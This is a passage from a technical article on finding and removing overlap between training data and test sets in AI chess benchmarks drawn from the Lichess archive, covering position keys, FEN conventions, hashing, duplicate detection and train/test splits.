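# Removing training overlap from test sets built on public game archives

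## Public game archives and how their contents reach AI models

A public game archive is a collection of recorded games that anyone can download. AI researchers train models on these games and also draw test positions from them to measure how well models play or reason. When the same game is used for both, a model may answer a test question from memory, and its score is then a poor measure of its skill. This problem is usually called contamination, which means that a model's training data contains test items or material that gives away their answers. Decontamination means removing the overlap from either the test set or the training data. Chess is the main case because a single archive, from the free chess site Lichess, supplies both a lot of training data and many of the tests.

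In puzzle 00sJ9 from the Lichess puzzle file, White has just moved a rook to g3, and Black can win a bishop with a four-move combination that starts with a rook check on e1. The puzzle would make a good test item because the question is short, there is one right answer, and the marker doesn't need to be a strong player. But the position comes from a real game, and the puzzle's record links to that game at ply 35, which is White's 18th move (a ply is one move by one player). The game was played before 12 December 2020, when Lichess featured the position as its daily puzzle. If a developer trained a model on all the Lichess games up to the end of 2020, the training data included this game and whatever Black played next. If the developer also used the puzzle file, the training data included the solution too. A tester could not tell from a correct answer alone whether that model had calculated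 the solution or recalled it.

### What the Lichess archive holds

The archive has four parts that matter for testing.

| Part | Size | What one record holds |
|---|---|---|
| Rated games of standard chess | 7,949,495,674 games, to June 2026 | Players, ratings, date and moves; engine scores in about 6% of games |
| Puzzles | 6,057,356, as of 29 July 2026 | A position, its solution, a difficulty rating, themes, a link to the source game |
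| Engine evaluations | 394,669,566 positions, as of 29 July 2026 | A position with engine scores and best lines |
| Tournament broadcasts | Over 900,000 games, at the end of 2025 | Moves, with engine comments in almost every game |

Lichess publishes its rated games in monthly files. The 162 files released so far take up 2.51 terabytes compressed and about seven times as much unpacked. The number of games per month grew from 121,332 in January 2013 to 46.8 million in January 2020. It roughly doubled during 2020 and has since stayed between about 85 and 108 million. The first half of 2026 added 537 million games.

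The games are in PGN (Portable Game Notation), a text format that records a game as a few header lines followed by its moves. A header line looks like `[WhiteElo "2100"]`, and the moves look like `1. e4 c5 2. Nf3 Nc6`. Some records also include scores from an engine, a program such as Stockfish that searches possible continuations and evaluates the position. The comment `[%eval 2.35]` means White is better by 2.35 pawns.

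A PGN record lists moves and leaves out the positions between them; software has to replay the game to recover those. A single position has its own format, FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation), which fits on one line. This is the FEN in the record of puzzle 00sJ9:

`r3r1k1/p4ppp/2p2n2/1p6/3P1qb1/2NQR3/PPB2PP1/R1B3K1 w - - 5 18`

The eight groups separated by slashes are the rows of the board, starting from Black's side. Capital letters stand for White's pieces, small letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares. The rest means that White is to move, neither side can castle, no en passant capture is available, five plies have passed since the last capture or pawn move, and the game has reached move 18. Because the two formats differ, a search for this string in a training corpus of PGN files will find nothing, even if the corpus contains the game the position came from.

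To make the puzzles, Lichess picked out interesting positions from 600 million games that already had engine analysis, then had Stockfish search each position again to 40 million nodes (a node is one position examined). The work took more than 100 years of processor time. At each step of a solution, every move but one makes the solver's position considerably worse. The exception is mate in one, where any move that gives mate counts. Software then tags the themes, and each attempt by a user counts as a rated game between the user and the puzzle, which is how puzzle 00sJ9 got its rating of 2671.

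The FEN in the file shows the position *before* the opponent's last move, and the solution starts with the second move in the list. For puzzle 00sJ9, the list begins `e3g3 e8e1`. White's rook moves from e3 to g3, and the solver must then find e8e1. A corpus search for the FEN as printed therefore looks for the position one ply before the puzzle starts.

The engine evaluations come from users' browsers, which run Stockfish while people analyse games on the site. One position can have several evaluations, which may disagree. In the sample record on the Lichess page, a search to depth 36 puts White 3.11 pawns ahead after a bishop move to e4. A shallower search, to depth 31, rates a pawn move, h5 to h6, slightly higher. Lichess recommends using the deepest search, but training on the file may still expose a model to both evaluations.

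According to Lichess' *End of Year Update 2025*, nearly all of this data carries a CC0 licence, which lets anyone download, change, redistribute or sell it without asking permission. The exception is the broadcast games, whose CC BY-SA 4.0 licence requires users to give credit and release derived works under the same licence. Lichess counts more than 200 academic papers that rely on its data, and mentions that Google DeepMind trained one model on the games and another on the puzzles. Because nobody has to ask permission, there is no list of the models trained on the archive.

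### Two routes into training data

The first route is deliberate use of the archives as training data. In *ChessGPT*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023) assembled a corpus to teach a language model chess. Its largest part by number of records is 17.5 million Lichess games from the February files of 2013 to 2017. They added 3.2 million Lichess puzzles, each rewritten as a short English paragraph that gives the FEN, the themes and the solution. They also generated 1.9 million exercises from games of March 2017, such as listing all the legal moves for a FEN. A test puzzle made from a 2020 game may well be among the 3.2 million puzzles, even though the game itself is certainly absent from the Lichess game files they used.

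Siu and Istead (2026) processed a far larger corpus for *UniMaia*, a chess model that adapts its play to instructions in plain English. The corpus contains about 5.2 billion Lichess games from 2013 to 2023, or some 265 billion positions, with the 2023 games held back for evaluation. Training used only about 67 million plies, though, roughly one for every 4,000 positions in the corpus, so a given test position from 2019 is in the corpus but was probably not used in training.

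A search of a model's training games can also underestimate overlap. UniMaia processes its instructions with a text encoder that Siu and Istead adapted from ChessGPT. The encoder had already been trained on other data, including 3.2 million solved puzzles, none of which would appear in a search of UniMaia's game corpus. An overlap check therefore has to cover the data behind a model's pretrained parts as well.

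Developers can also deliberately train general-purpose models on games, as OpenAI did when it included chess games in GPT-4's pretraining data. This takes little effort because Lichess keeps ready-to-load copies of its files on Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets and models. The copy of the standard games is listed at 6.11 billion rows.

The second route is general web collection, which picks up chess text without anyone selecting it. Feng and colleagues searched five existing text collections used to train language models (C4, the Pile, OSCAR, RedPajama and Wikipedia) and found about 1.1 million documents about chess, counting a document once for each collection it appears in. It is unclear from this figure how many of the documents contain a game or a puzzle. Their sample from C4 is a notice about the Irish championships, which would not help with solving a puzzle, but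 their sample from chess blogs includes a complete 1957 game between Arpad Elo and Bobby Fischer. Web collection probably gives a model many copies of a famous game, but perhaps none of an anonymous blitz game on Lichess.

Chess test sets for language models draw on the same archives. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) report that 3,100 of the 3,500 questions in *ChessQA*, their benchmark for language models, come from Lichess puzzles, broadcasts and evaluations. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) uses 1,118 Lichess puzzles and acknowledges that it "cannot exclude pretraining exposure". *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) uses Lichess puzzles for both training and testing, with 19,200 training samples cut from them and 10,000 held-out puzzles for the test.

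Training and test sets can come from the same archive without sharing any positions. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models on Lichess games from 2022, trained them further on 156,000 Lichess puzzles, and tested them on another 1,480. They made sure that no board position occurs in more than one of the three sets. They could do this because they trained the models from scratch and had all the data, whereas someone testing a commercial model does not have its training data.

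### Four kinds of leak

How much an overlap reveals about the test answers depends on what the training data contains and what the model must do on the test. There are four cases to distinguish.

The mildest overlap is *the position alone*, where the test position occurs in the training data but its answer does not. For example, ChessGPT's exercises on legal moves show which moves are possible in a position but not which is best. Training on such an exercise gives a model a small advantage on a best-move test. But ChessQA also has questions that ask for all the legal moves in a position, and the same exercise would contain the complete answer to those.

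The most direct leak occurs when an archive contains both a test position and its answer. For example, one hard ChessQA item gives a FEN with Black to move and expects the knight move `d7f6`. Wen and colleagues take the answers to such items from the Lichess puzzle file. Another group of questions asks the model to estimate an engine's evaluation, and the correct scores come from the Lichess evaluation file. Together these groups make up 1,400 of the 3,500 questions. Both files are public, so a developer who trains on them also trains on the answers to these questions, even without knowing about ChessQA.

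*The source game with its continuation* is less visible. The game record doesn't explicitly contain the test position, but a model that learns from the record by predicting the next move has been trained on that exact position. For 00sJ9, the model received the first 35 plies and had to predict the 36th.

The 36th ply, however, is the move a human played, perhaps with seconds left on the clock. If Black overlooked the rook check, a model trained on the game learns the wrong move. In the sample broadcast game on the Lichess page, Black is 3.55 pawns ahead before playing a rook to c8 on move 24, which cuts the lead to 1.35 pawns. The engine's comment reads "Blunder. Re4 was best." Keeping the comments in the training data leaks the right answer to that position, but if a developer strips them out, only the blunder remains. Contamination of this kind can therefore lower a score as well as raise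 it, so a poor result doesn't prove that a test is clean.

The last type is the *near duplicate*, a position that differs from a training position only in details that do not change the answer. Suppose that in 00sJ9 Black's a-pawn stood on a6 instead of a7. No move in the solution involves that pawn, so the whole line is still legal and still wins the bishop. An exact comparison would not match the two positions, but a model that had memorised the original would probably still find the rook check. Other small changes can affect the answer. If Black's h-pawn stood on h6 instead of h7, it would occupy a square that Black's queen needs later in the line, and it would take an engine to determine whether the rook check is still best.

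### When an overlap matters

Some tests are supposed to contain familiar material. Feng and colleagues give a model the first moves of a game and ask it to pick the name of the opening, using a Lichess list of about 3,500 named openings. Nobody can work out the name "Sicilian Defence" from the moves without having come across it before. Removing every opening the model might have seen would therefore leave no useful questions. The overlap is harmless as long as the tester claims only to measure knowledge of openings. Siu and Istead acknowledge that their own opening test may partly reward memorised terminology over deeper understanding.

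Siu and Istead mostly score their model on human move prediction, or how often it picks the move that a person actually played. In such a test, the correct answer is always the move that followed in the source game, even if it was a blunder. A source-game leak is therefore more damaging than in a best-move test. The puzzle file gives away less, because the best move may differ from the move played.

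A test of reasoning in new positions has the strictest requirements. Wen and colleagues want their scores to reflect "genuine chess understanding rather than recall of a few memorized patterns", so all four kinds of leak count against an item. Positions from the first few moves are hardly usable, because every standard game in the archive starts from the same position and the games diverge only gradually.

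The test-builder therefore has to fix the test's purpose before filtering, because the purpose determines which files to compare and which matches to remove. A builder who filters first and chooses the purpose after seeing the scores can pick whichever claim the remaining items happen to support. Puzzle 00sJ9, for example, can stay in a test of what a model remembers from its training data, but it has to be removed from a test of calculation in unfamiliar positions if that data includes either the puzzle or its source game.

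## Deciding when two game records count as the same

To find out whether a training set contains the source game of puzzle 00sJ9, a tester needs a rule for when two records match. Comparing the files as text is unreliable, because one copy of a game may include engine scores and clock times that another lacks. Even two downloads from the same site can differ. Lichess lists as a known issue that some exports up to December 2020 omit Black's move numbers after comments, and says a later export may include them. The comparison should therefore use the moves and positions. The unit compared can be the complete game, the move prefix (the moves from the start up to a given ply) or the position.

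### Games, prefixes and positions

Two records match as complete games if they list the same moves from first to last. Comparing complete games helps find copies of a game from different archives. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to imitate ten grandmasters, using about 61,000 games from Lichess, Chess.com and the PGN Mentor archive. They stripped comments and marks such as "?!" from the records, then deleted duplicates that had the same moves, grandmaster and colour.

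Because the rule includes the grandmaster, a game between two of the ten players stays in both players' collections. Frisoni and colleagues split each collection into training and test games separately, so the same game can be used to train one player's model and test the other's. This probably does little harm, because they trained each model only on its own player's moves.

Comparing complete games also fails if the two records end differently. Many grandmaster games end when a player resigns, so Frisoni and colleagues used Stockfish to look for a forced mate within ten moves of the end and added the mating moves to the record. A search for the original game would miss the extended copy, even though a model trained on that copy has been trained on every position in the original.

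If both records come from Lichess, comparing game identifiers is quicker. The link in puzzle 00sJ9 contains the identifier `gyFeQsOE`, and each game in the monthly files has the same kind of link in its header. The tester first has to remove the ply number, and sometimes the word "black", from the puzzle link. This method works only if the developer kept the identifiers in the training set.

A prefix match requires two games to agree only up to a given ply, so it would catch the extended copies. It suits models that take a game as a list of moves, because the prefix is the input from which such a model predicts the next move. Both move lists have to use the same notation. For example, the opening knight move written as `Nf3` in PGN is `g1f3` in UCI, the notation used in the Lichess puzzle file.

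A position match ignores how the game reached that position, so it can find transpositions (different move orders that lead to the same position), which a prefix comparison cannot. For example, in SWI-Prolog's *chess db*, a database package for chess games, the search by position finds transpositions that the search by opening moves misses. Every prefix match is also a position match, because the same moves from the same start always lead to the same position.

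### One test set measured three ways

In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) applied all three units to one test set. Their models read the moves of a game and must give the exact state of the board after every ply, including castling rights and both move counters. The 10 million games for training and validation come from the Lichess file for March 2025, and the 10,000 test games come from the file for April 2025. Walker and Lyons computed a hash (a number that a fixed formula derives from a piece of data) of each game's identifier and used the games whose hash fell in a set range for validation, which left 9,950,187 games for training.

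Because the months differ, no single game should be in both files. Two pairs of players can still play the same moves, so Walker and Lyons searched all 680,158,984 training states for matches. They did the same for 10,000 games in which a program chose legal moves at random.

| Unit | Overlap, human games | Human games without starting positions | Random games without starting positions |
|---|---|---|---|
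| Complete game | 5 of 10,000 | 5 of 10,000 | 0 of 10,000 |
| Move prefix | 17.24% of states | 16.0% | 0.9% |
| Position | 22.52% of states | 21.4% | 2.0% |

Walker and Lyons count the starting position of every game as a state. All 10,000 of these match automatically, so they provide no information about the test. Excluding them lowers the prefix matches from 120,604 of 699,713 states to 110,604 of 689,713, and the position matches from 157,565 to 147,565 out of the same totals.

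More than a fifth of the test positions after the start also occur in the training games, although comparing only complete games would have shown an overlap of 0.05%. Comparing only prefixes would have missed 36,961 of these position matches, or a quarter of them.

The prefix count also gives the average depth of the overlap. Once a test game has left all the training games, none of its later prefixes can match, so 110,604 matches in 10,000 games mean that a test game follows some training game for 11 plies on average. The random games do so for only 3 plies. These averages are a fairer comparison than the percentages in the table, because the random games are nearly five times as long and their early matches make up a smaller share of the total.

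Which unit to use depends on what the model receives as the question. In Walker and Lyons' test, the question is a list of moves, so a prefix match is the more serious leak because the model has trained on the same input with the same answer. If only the position matches, the model has seen the same board as the answer to a different list of moves, and one of the counters may differ as well. In a best-move test that presents a FEN, the position is the entire question, so the tester should match by position.

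Walker and Lyons also report accuracy on the unseen states alone, which is good practice whenever some overlap remains. Their four largest models get between 99.95% and 99.99% of all states in the human games exactly right. The range is 99.93% to 99.98% on both the 579,109 states with unseen prefixes and the 542,148 states with unseen positions. Overlap therefore explains almost none of the score. Even the small drop may have nothing to do with memorization, since unseen states tend to come later in a game, when the model has more moves to track.

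How soon games diverge depends on the players and the number of games compared. Among the grandmaster games that Frisoni and colleagues collected, only 3.5% of prefixes still occur more than once by ply 30 (15 moves by each side), which they call move 30. About 60% of the repeats come from the same player reusing an opening, and the rest from different players following the same known lines.

The full Lichess archive has about 800 times as many games as Walker and Lyons' training set, so a test game would probably match some game in the archive for more than 11 plies. Most of the overlap between unrelated games should still be in the opening. Puzzle 00sJ9 starts after ply 35, and a match that late is probably with the source game or a copy of it.

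### Building a position key

A position key is a standard form of a position, and two positions count as the same if their keys are identical. A tester can build one from a FEN, which has six fields, by keeping four and dropping two:

1. Take the piece placement, the part of the FEN with the slashes.
2. Add the side to move, because the same pieces pose a different problem for White than for Black.
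3. Add the castling rights. After 1.e4 e5 2.Ke2 Ke7 3.Ke1 Ke8 the pieces stand exactly as they did after 1.e4 e5, but neither side can castle any more.
4. Add the en passant square if a capture there is legal. A pawn that has just advanced two squares can be captured as if it had advanced only one, but only on the very next move. As the Chess Programming Wiki's *En passant* explains, this possibility has to be part of the position, since the pieces alone do not reveal it.
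5. Drop the halfmove clock, which counts the plies since the last capture or pawn move, and the fullmove number.

Walker and Lyons used the same four parts for their position comparison. A common transposition shows why the counters have to go. These are the full FENs after 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 and after 1.c4 e6 2.d4 Nf6:

`rnbqkb1r/pppp1ppp/4pn2/8/2PP4/8/PP2PPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 3`

`rnbqkb1r/pppp1ppp/4pn2/8/2PP4/8/PP2PPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 1 3`

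When two games reach the same position by different move orders, their halfmove clocks can differ even though the pieces and legal moves are the same. The clock might be 0 in one game because Black has just moved a pawn, and 1 in the other because Black has just moved a knight. A comparison of full FENs would miss this match. It would also miss a match when one game takes more moves than the other to reach the position, because the fullmove numbers would differ. The chess package for SWI-Prolog leaves both counts out of its stored positions so that positions that look the same are identical in the database.

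Dropping the clock can cause errors in a few endgames. A player can claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the best move may change as the clock approaches 100. If a test contains such positions, the tester should check their matches by hand. A key made from a FEN also cannot account for draws by repetition, because a FEN does not record earlier positions.

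The Lichess file of engine evaluations leaves the two move counters out of its FENs, as in this sample record: `2bq1rk1/pr3ppn/1p2p3/7P/2pP1B1P/2P5/PPQ2PB1/R3R1K1 w - -`. A tester can cut the test FENs down to the same four fields and compare them directly, provided both sets follow the same en passant rule.

### Where identical positions get different keys

Programs disagree about the en passant field as early as White's first move. After 1.e4, some write the first of these lines and others the second:

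`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR b KQkq e3 0 1`

`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR b KQkq - 0 1`

Two FEN strings for the same position can differ in the en passant field. After White plays e2-e4, the PGN standard requires the string to include e3 as the en passant square, even if no black pawn can capture there, whereas Lichess includes it only if a capture is legal. A user warned in a Lichess forum thread, *Probably minor bug in fen strings (en passant)*, that many identical positions from different sources would therefore look different. Lichess replied that the behaviour was deliberate.

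A third convention, X-FEN, lies between the two. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Forsyth-Edwards Notation*, X-FEN includes the en passant square only if an enemy pawn stands beside the pawn that has just moved. A user in the forum thread adds that X-FEN includes the square even if capturing would expose the king to check. In the user's example, White has a king on h5 and a pawn on g5, Black has a rook on a5, and Black plays a pawn from f7 to f5. Capturing en passant would remove both pawns from the row between the rook and the king, leaving White in check. The capture is illegal, so Lichess writes a dash where X-FEN has f6.

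The tester can fix this by recomputing the en passant field for both the test items and the training positions with one program, keeping the square only if a capture is legal. Exporting the position after 1.e4 shows whether a program follows the PGN standard, and the position with the rook on a5 distinguishes X-FEN from the Lichess rule. Castling rights can cause a similar mismatch. Shredder-FEN, a variant of the format that many chess programs support, replaces the letters `KQkq` with the files of the rooks, so the tester should also convert the castling fields to one notation.

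The FENs in the Lichess puzzle file, which lag one ply behind the puzzles, set a different trap. For puzzle 00sJ9, the tester has to play White's rook move first, which gives this key:

`r3r1k1/p4ppp/2p2n2/1p6/3P1qb1/2NQ2R1/PPB2PP1/R1B3K1 b - -`

Searching for the stored position instead would find the source game, which contains both positions, but it would miss training items that contain only the later one, such as an engine evaluation or another game in which the rook reached g3 from a different square. It would also flag games in which White chose another move and the puzzle never arose. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) describes its Lichess puzzles as starting with the solver's move, so an overlap check on its 100 test puzzles should use the later position.

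### Symmetrical positions

Some positions differ on the board but pose the same problem. In chess, swapping the colours always gives an equivalent position, as long as the rows, the side to move, the castling rights and any en passant square are swapped too. Puzzle 00sJ9 then becomes:

`r1b3k1/ppb2pp1/2nq2r1/3p1QB1/1P6/2P2N2/P4PPP/R3R1K1 w - -`

White is now the side to move, and the winning rook check goes from e1 to e8 instead of from e8 to e1. The two keys have little in common, but a model that has learned one solution may be able to apply it to the other. Some chess networks always turn the board so that the side to move is at the bottom, which makes the two positions the same input.

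Mirroring a position left to right gives an equivalent position only if neither player can still castle, because castling works differently on the kingside and queenside. In puzzle 00sJ9 neither player can castle, so the mirrored puzzle has the same solution, with the rook going from d8 to d1. A position like this has four equivalent forms: the original, the colour swap, the mirror image, and the mirror image with colours swapped.

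A Go board has eight symmetries, four rotations and their mirror images, because the rules are the same in every direction, so the 361 possible first moves on a full-size board reduce to 55 distinct ones. A key for a Go position must include the arrangement of stones, the side to move and any point where the ko rule forbids an immediate recapture. Swapping colours is less safe than in chess because White usually receives extra points for moving second, so the swap can change who is ahead.

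For a test of calculation in unfamiliar positions, it makes sense to count all symmetrical forms of a position as the same. The tester can do this by storing every form of each test item and leaving the training data unchanged. This will not find test positions that merely resemble ones in the training data, which need other checks.

### Searching a whole archive

A test might have 10,000 items to compare against the Lichess archive of standard games, which contains very roughly 480 billion positions, counting repeats. Walker and Lyons' training games average 68.4 states, which would give 544 billion positions for 7.95 billion games, but they left out games of fewer than 10 full moves. The corpus that Siu and Istead processed for UniMaia works out to about 51 positions per game, which would give 405 billion.

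A 64-bit hash takes up 8 bytes, so hashes for the whole archive would fill almost 4 terabytes. Hashes for the 10,000 test items need only 80 kilobytes. The tester should therefore keep the test set in memory and stream the training data past it:

1. Compute the key of every test item, including its symmetrical forms if they count, and store each key with its hash.
2. Decompress the training files one at a time and replay each game. Lichess gives a command that passes the decompressed games straight to a program, so the unpacked files never have to be stored.
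3. After every ply, compute the key and its hash, and look the hash up in the table.
4. If the hash is there, compare the full keys. If they agree, save the game identifier, the ply and the next move.

The next move is worth saving because it shows whether the game also contained the answer. The program should also log any game it cannot replay. Lichess, for example, has seven known games with illegal castling moves, all from August 2016 or earlier.

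Chess programs usually compute the hash with Zobrist hashing. The program assigns a random 64-bit number to each combination of piece and square, and others to the side to move, the castling rights and the en passant file. It then combines the numbers that apply to a position using exclusive or (XOR). Since a move affects only a few squares, the program can update the previous hash instead of starting again. Identical positions in the test and training sets will have matching hashes only if both sets are hashed with the same random numbers.

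Two different positions can get the same hash by accident. There are 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible values, and if the hash spreads positions evenly over them, the expected number of false matches is the number of pairs divided by the number of values:

10,000 × 4.8 × 10¹¹ ÷ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 0.0003

A tester would have to run a search like this several thousand times to expect one false match. Storing four forms of each item raises the expected number of false matches per search to about 0.001, and checking all 6.06 million Lichess puzzles in their original form raises it to about 0.16. A 32-bit hash would be far too short, because each test item would have more than a hundred expected false matches.

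A hash collision can make two different positions look the same, so a tester who doesn't compare the full keys may remove a clean item from the test, which does little harm. A collision cannot hide a real match, because identical keys always have identical hashes. Mistakes in the key are more dangerous, because a leftover counter, the wrong en passant rule or a position from the wrong ply can hide a real overlap and leave the contaminated item in the test.

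Testing the key is therefore more useful than lengthening the hash. One test is to take a few hundred puzzles whose source games are known to be in a monthly file and check that the search finds every game. The sample should include puzzles in which the opponent has just moved a pawn two squares, because an en passant error would affect these. It should also include a transposition, such as the pair of openings above, because searching only for source games would not reveal a counter left in the key.

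Several existing tools can reduce how much software the tester has to write. Older programs such as Scoutfish, pgn-extract and CQL need uncompressed PGN files, which are large. The blog post *Aix* introduces an extension of the same name that lets the database program DuckDB query Lichess games in a compressed format. The December 2025 file is 15.5 gigabytes in the fastest-to-read version of that format. A query that collected the destination of every king move in it took 92 seconds on 24 processor threads. At that rate, one pass over the whole archive would take a little over two hours, though looking up every position could well take longer.

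DuckDB's *Efficiently query large chess game collections* lists a function that returns the FEN at a chosen point in a game and another that tests whether any position in a game fits a partial FEN. These are convenient for checking a few items by hand, but for 10,000 items the hash table is better because it checks all of them in a single pass. For prefix matching, another DuckDB extension reads compressed PGN files directly, strips out comments and tests whether a game begins with a given list of moves.

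## Splitting an archive and removing overlap when the training data is known

A builder who has the training data can do more than count matches. Choosing the test games carefully prevents a lot of overlap, and a filter can remove most of the rest. The work goes in this order:

1. Merge the collections, and give each game a tag that names its source.
2. Remove duplicate games.
3. Split the remaining games into a training set and a test set.
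4. Search the training set for the test positions and remove the matches.

Splitting before removing duplicates can put one copy of a game in the training set and another in the test set. Searching for duplicates within each set afterwards would miss the pair, because each set holds only one copy. The position filter can run only once the builder knows which positions are in the test. It can also catch copies that the duplicate search missed, because two copies of a game pass through the same positions even if their headers differ.

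If another team has already trained the model, the builder cannot change the training set but can still use the same steps to choose test games and drop the ones that match the training data.

### Why one game appears several times

The Lichess files of rated games need little cleaning because every game has its own identifier, but collections of tournament games need much more. ChessMonitor, a chess statistics site, analysed over 22 million PGN records from more than 20 sources and found nearly 10 million different games, so more than half the records were copies.

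Copies often differ in the spelling of names. Lumbra74, who compiled a free collection, discussed the problem with other Lichess forum users in *Free chess game database with over 11 million games*. One of them had found three copies of a game that Alexey Diulger played on 8 December 2002, with the opponent's name written as "Chirila, C.", "Chirila, C.." and "Chirila, Ioan-Cristian". Transliteration adds more variants, such as Kortschnoj and Korchnoi.

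Event names are no more reliable. Lumbra74 first removed games with the same moves and the same site, event or round. About half a million games with duplicate moves remained, and in the first 100 that Lumbra74 checked, the sites, events and rounds were completely different. Deleting these copies left 9,386,860 games, and a looser rule for names later reduced the collection to 8,675,290.

Dates and results can also be wrong, and the moves may differ if one source received only part of the game. Some copies contain material that others lack. The games of the 2024 Tata Steel tournament are in both the Lichess broadcasts and The Week in Chess, a weekly collection of tournament games, but only the broadcast version records how long each move took. An engine comment in one copy matters more than move times, because it may reveal the answer to a test item.

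### How duplicate finders decide

The free command-line program pgn-extract ignores the headers. It computes one hash from the final position and another from the sequence of moves, and treats two games as duplicates if both hashes match. All three copies of the Diulger game would match if their moves are the same. A copy that lacks the last few moves would not match, because both hashes would differ.

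The `--fuzzydepth` option compares games only by their position after a given number of plies. With a depth of 40, it matches two copies of a game that both run past ply 40, even if one ends before the other. It also matches unrelated games that reach the same position at that ply. Such matches should be uncommon among strong players, since few move prefixes in Frisoni and colleagues' grandmaster games still recurred at ply 30.

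Scid, a free database program, takes nearly the opposite approach. According to Scid vs. PC's *Database Maintenance*, the manual for a version still in use, two games count as duplicates only if the players' names match exactly, along with any other headers the user selects. With the "same moves" option, the moves must also match up to the end of the shorter game or up to move 60. The search finds cut-off copies but misses copies with respelled names, so it makes sense to run the spellchecker first. In an example from Scid's *Database maintenance*, the spellchecker changes "Kramnik,V.", "Vladimir Kramnik" and "V. Kramnik" to "Kramnik, Vladimir".

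The looser rule Lumbra74 used compares only the first four letters of each name, along with the colours, year, result and moves. It matches every spelling of Chirila, but it would not match "Vladimir Kramnik" with "Kramnik, Vladimir", or Kortschnoj with Korchnoi, whose fourth letters differ.

The commercial program described in ChessBase's *Find double games* lets the user require exact or similar names, tournaments and moves, or ignore them. It can also ignore the year and result. If the user ignores the moves, the program compares only the ECO code, a standard label for the opening. ChessBase warns that this will probably flag many games that aren't duplicates.

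| Program and setting | Respelled name | Cut-off copy |
|---|---|---|
| pgn-extract, default | Finds it | Misses it |
| pgn-extract, `--fuzzydepth 40` | Finds it | Finds it if both copies run past ply 40 |
| Scid vs. PC, "same moves" | Misses it unless the user corrects the name first | Finds it |
| ChessBase, "similar" names | Finds many | Depends on the setting for moves |

A builder can find both kinds of copy by ignoring the names and sorting the games alphabetically by their moves. If one game's moves are the beginning of another's, they are also the beginning of the next game in the sorted list, so comparing each game with the next finds every cut-off copy. The builder should set a minimum length of perhaps 40 plies, so that a game abandoned after three moves doesn't count as a copy of every game with the same opening.

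Matching should be loose when removing duplicates for a test set, because losing a few unique games from a pool of millions does almost no harm, whereas a missed duplicate can put the same game in both the training and test sets. Someone compiling a collection for chess players has to be more careful about deleting unique games. Lumbra74 asked the other users whether they would rather keep some duplicates or lose an unknown number of unique games.

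Even so, some copies will remain. In a later version of the same collection, Lumbra74 expected a further search with Scid to find another 1,500 to 2,000 duplicates. The main causes were names with very different spellings and copies whose lengths differed by more than 30%. Chessify, which removed many duplicates from its own databases in 2026, says no such process is guaranteed to find them all.

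When the training and test games are already in separate files, pgn-extract can compare them directly:

`pgn-extract -ctrain.pgn -D -oclean.pgn test.pgn`

The program writes to `clean.pgn` only the test games that have no duplicate in `train.pgn`. It can keep its table of games on disk, using 16 bytes per game, or about 127 gigabytes for all the standard games on Lichess.

### What each split leaves behind

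After removing duplicates, the builder has to decide which unit to keep together. The usual choices are the position, the game, the player and the date.

| Split by | What it separates | What can still be on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Identical positions | Neighbouring positions from the same game |
| Game | All positions from one game | Openings, simple endings, players, missed duplicates |
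| Player | All games by one person | Openings, simple endings |
| Date | Games from before and after a boundary | Openings, simple endings, players, copies with wrong dates |

#### By position

A split by position puts each position in the training or test set at random. It is the weakest of the four, because neighbouring positions from one game are nearly the same and often have the same answer.

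The Go program AlphaGo shows how much a model can learn from such neighbours. Its value network takes a position and predicts who will win. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, first trained this network on complete games from the KGS Go server. Successive positions in a game differ by just one stone, but they all have the same label, the game's result. The network memorised these results. Its mean squared error (the average squared difference between the predicted and actual result) was 0.19 on the training set and 0.37 on the test set.

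Silver and colleagues then had an AlphaGo network play against itself and built a new set of 30 million positions, each from a different game. After training on this set, the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on the test positions. The gap between training and test error, which is the sign of memorisation, shrank from 0.18 to 0.008. The test errors from the two datasets are hard to compare, because results may be easier to predict in self-play than in human games.

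The number of separate games explains the difference. The KGS data also contained about 30 million positions, but a game of Go lasts around 150 moves, so they would have come from only about 200,000 games. The network therefore had about 200,000 results to memorise and saw each about 150 times.

A random split by position would probably have hidden the problem. Nearly every test position would have had a neighbour in the training set with the same label, so the test error would have been close to the training error. The same can happen in chess whenever the label, such as the result or a player's rating, applies to the whole game.

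Best-move tests have a similar weakness. The solution to puzzle 00sJ9 is four moves long, so the position after the rook check and White's reply is itself a puzzle. If the training set includes that later position and its answer, the model has trained on most of the solution to the original puzzle.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a chess model that predicts human moves. Another experiment in the paper has a split of this kind. The task is to predict whether more than 10% of the players who face a common position will blunder. The test positions are a 10% sample of about 1.2 million common positions, so a test position can directly follow a training position in the same opening. The best network was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 67.7% for the best network that predicted blunders in single decisions from the board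 alone. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that grouping many players' decisions reduces noise. That is plausible, but having neighbouring positions in the training and test sets may have helped too.

#### By game

Splitting by game keeps all positions from a game together, which prevents the AlphaGo problem. The builder can shuffle the games and divide the list, or assign each game by a hash of its identifier, as Walker and Lyons did for their validation set. In a merged collection, hashing the first 40 plies is safer than hashing the identifier, because two copies of a game will then go to the same side of the split even if the duplicate search missed them, provided both have at least 40 plies.

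Positions from the same game are also a problem when they are all in the test set, because a model that misjudges one may misjudge the next ten for the same reason. A thousand positions from 20 games therefore measure the model's accuracy much less precisely than a thousand positions from a thousand games. The tester can take one position per game, or calculate the margin of error by treating each game as a single unit.

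#### By player

Splitting by player puts all of a person's games on one side. This suits tests of whether a model can predict people whose games it has never seen. It also removes some repeated openings, because players tend to reuse their openings, as the grandmasters in Frisoni and colleagues' collections did. The effect would be smaller on Lichess, where each player accounts for a tiny part of the archive.

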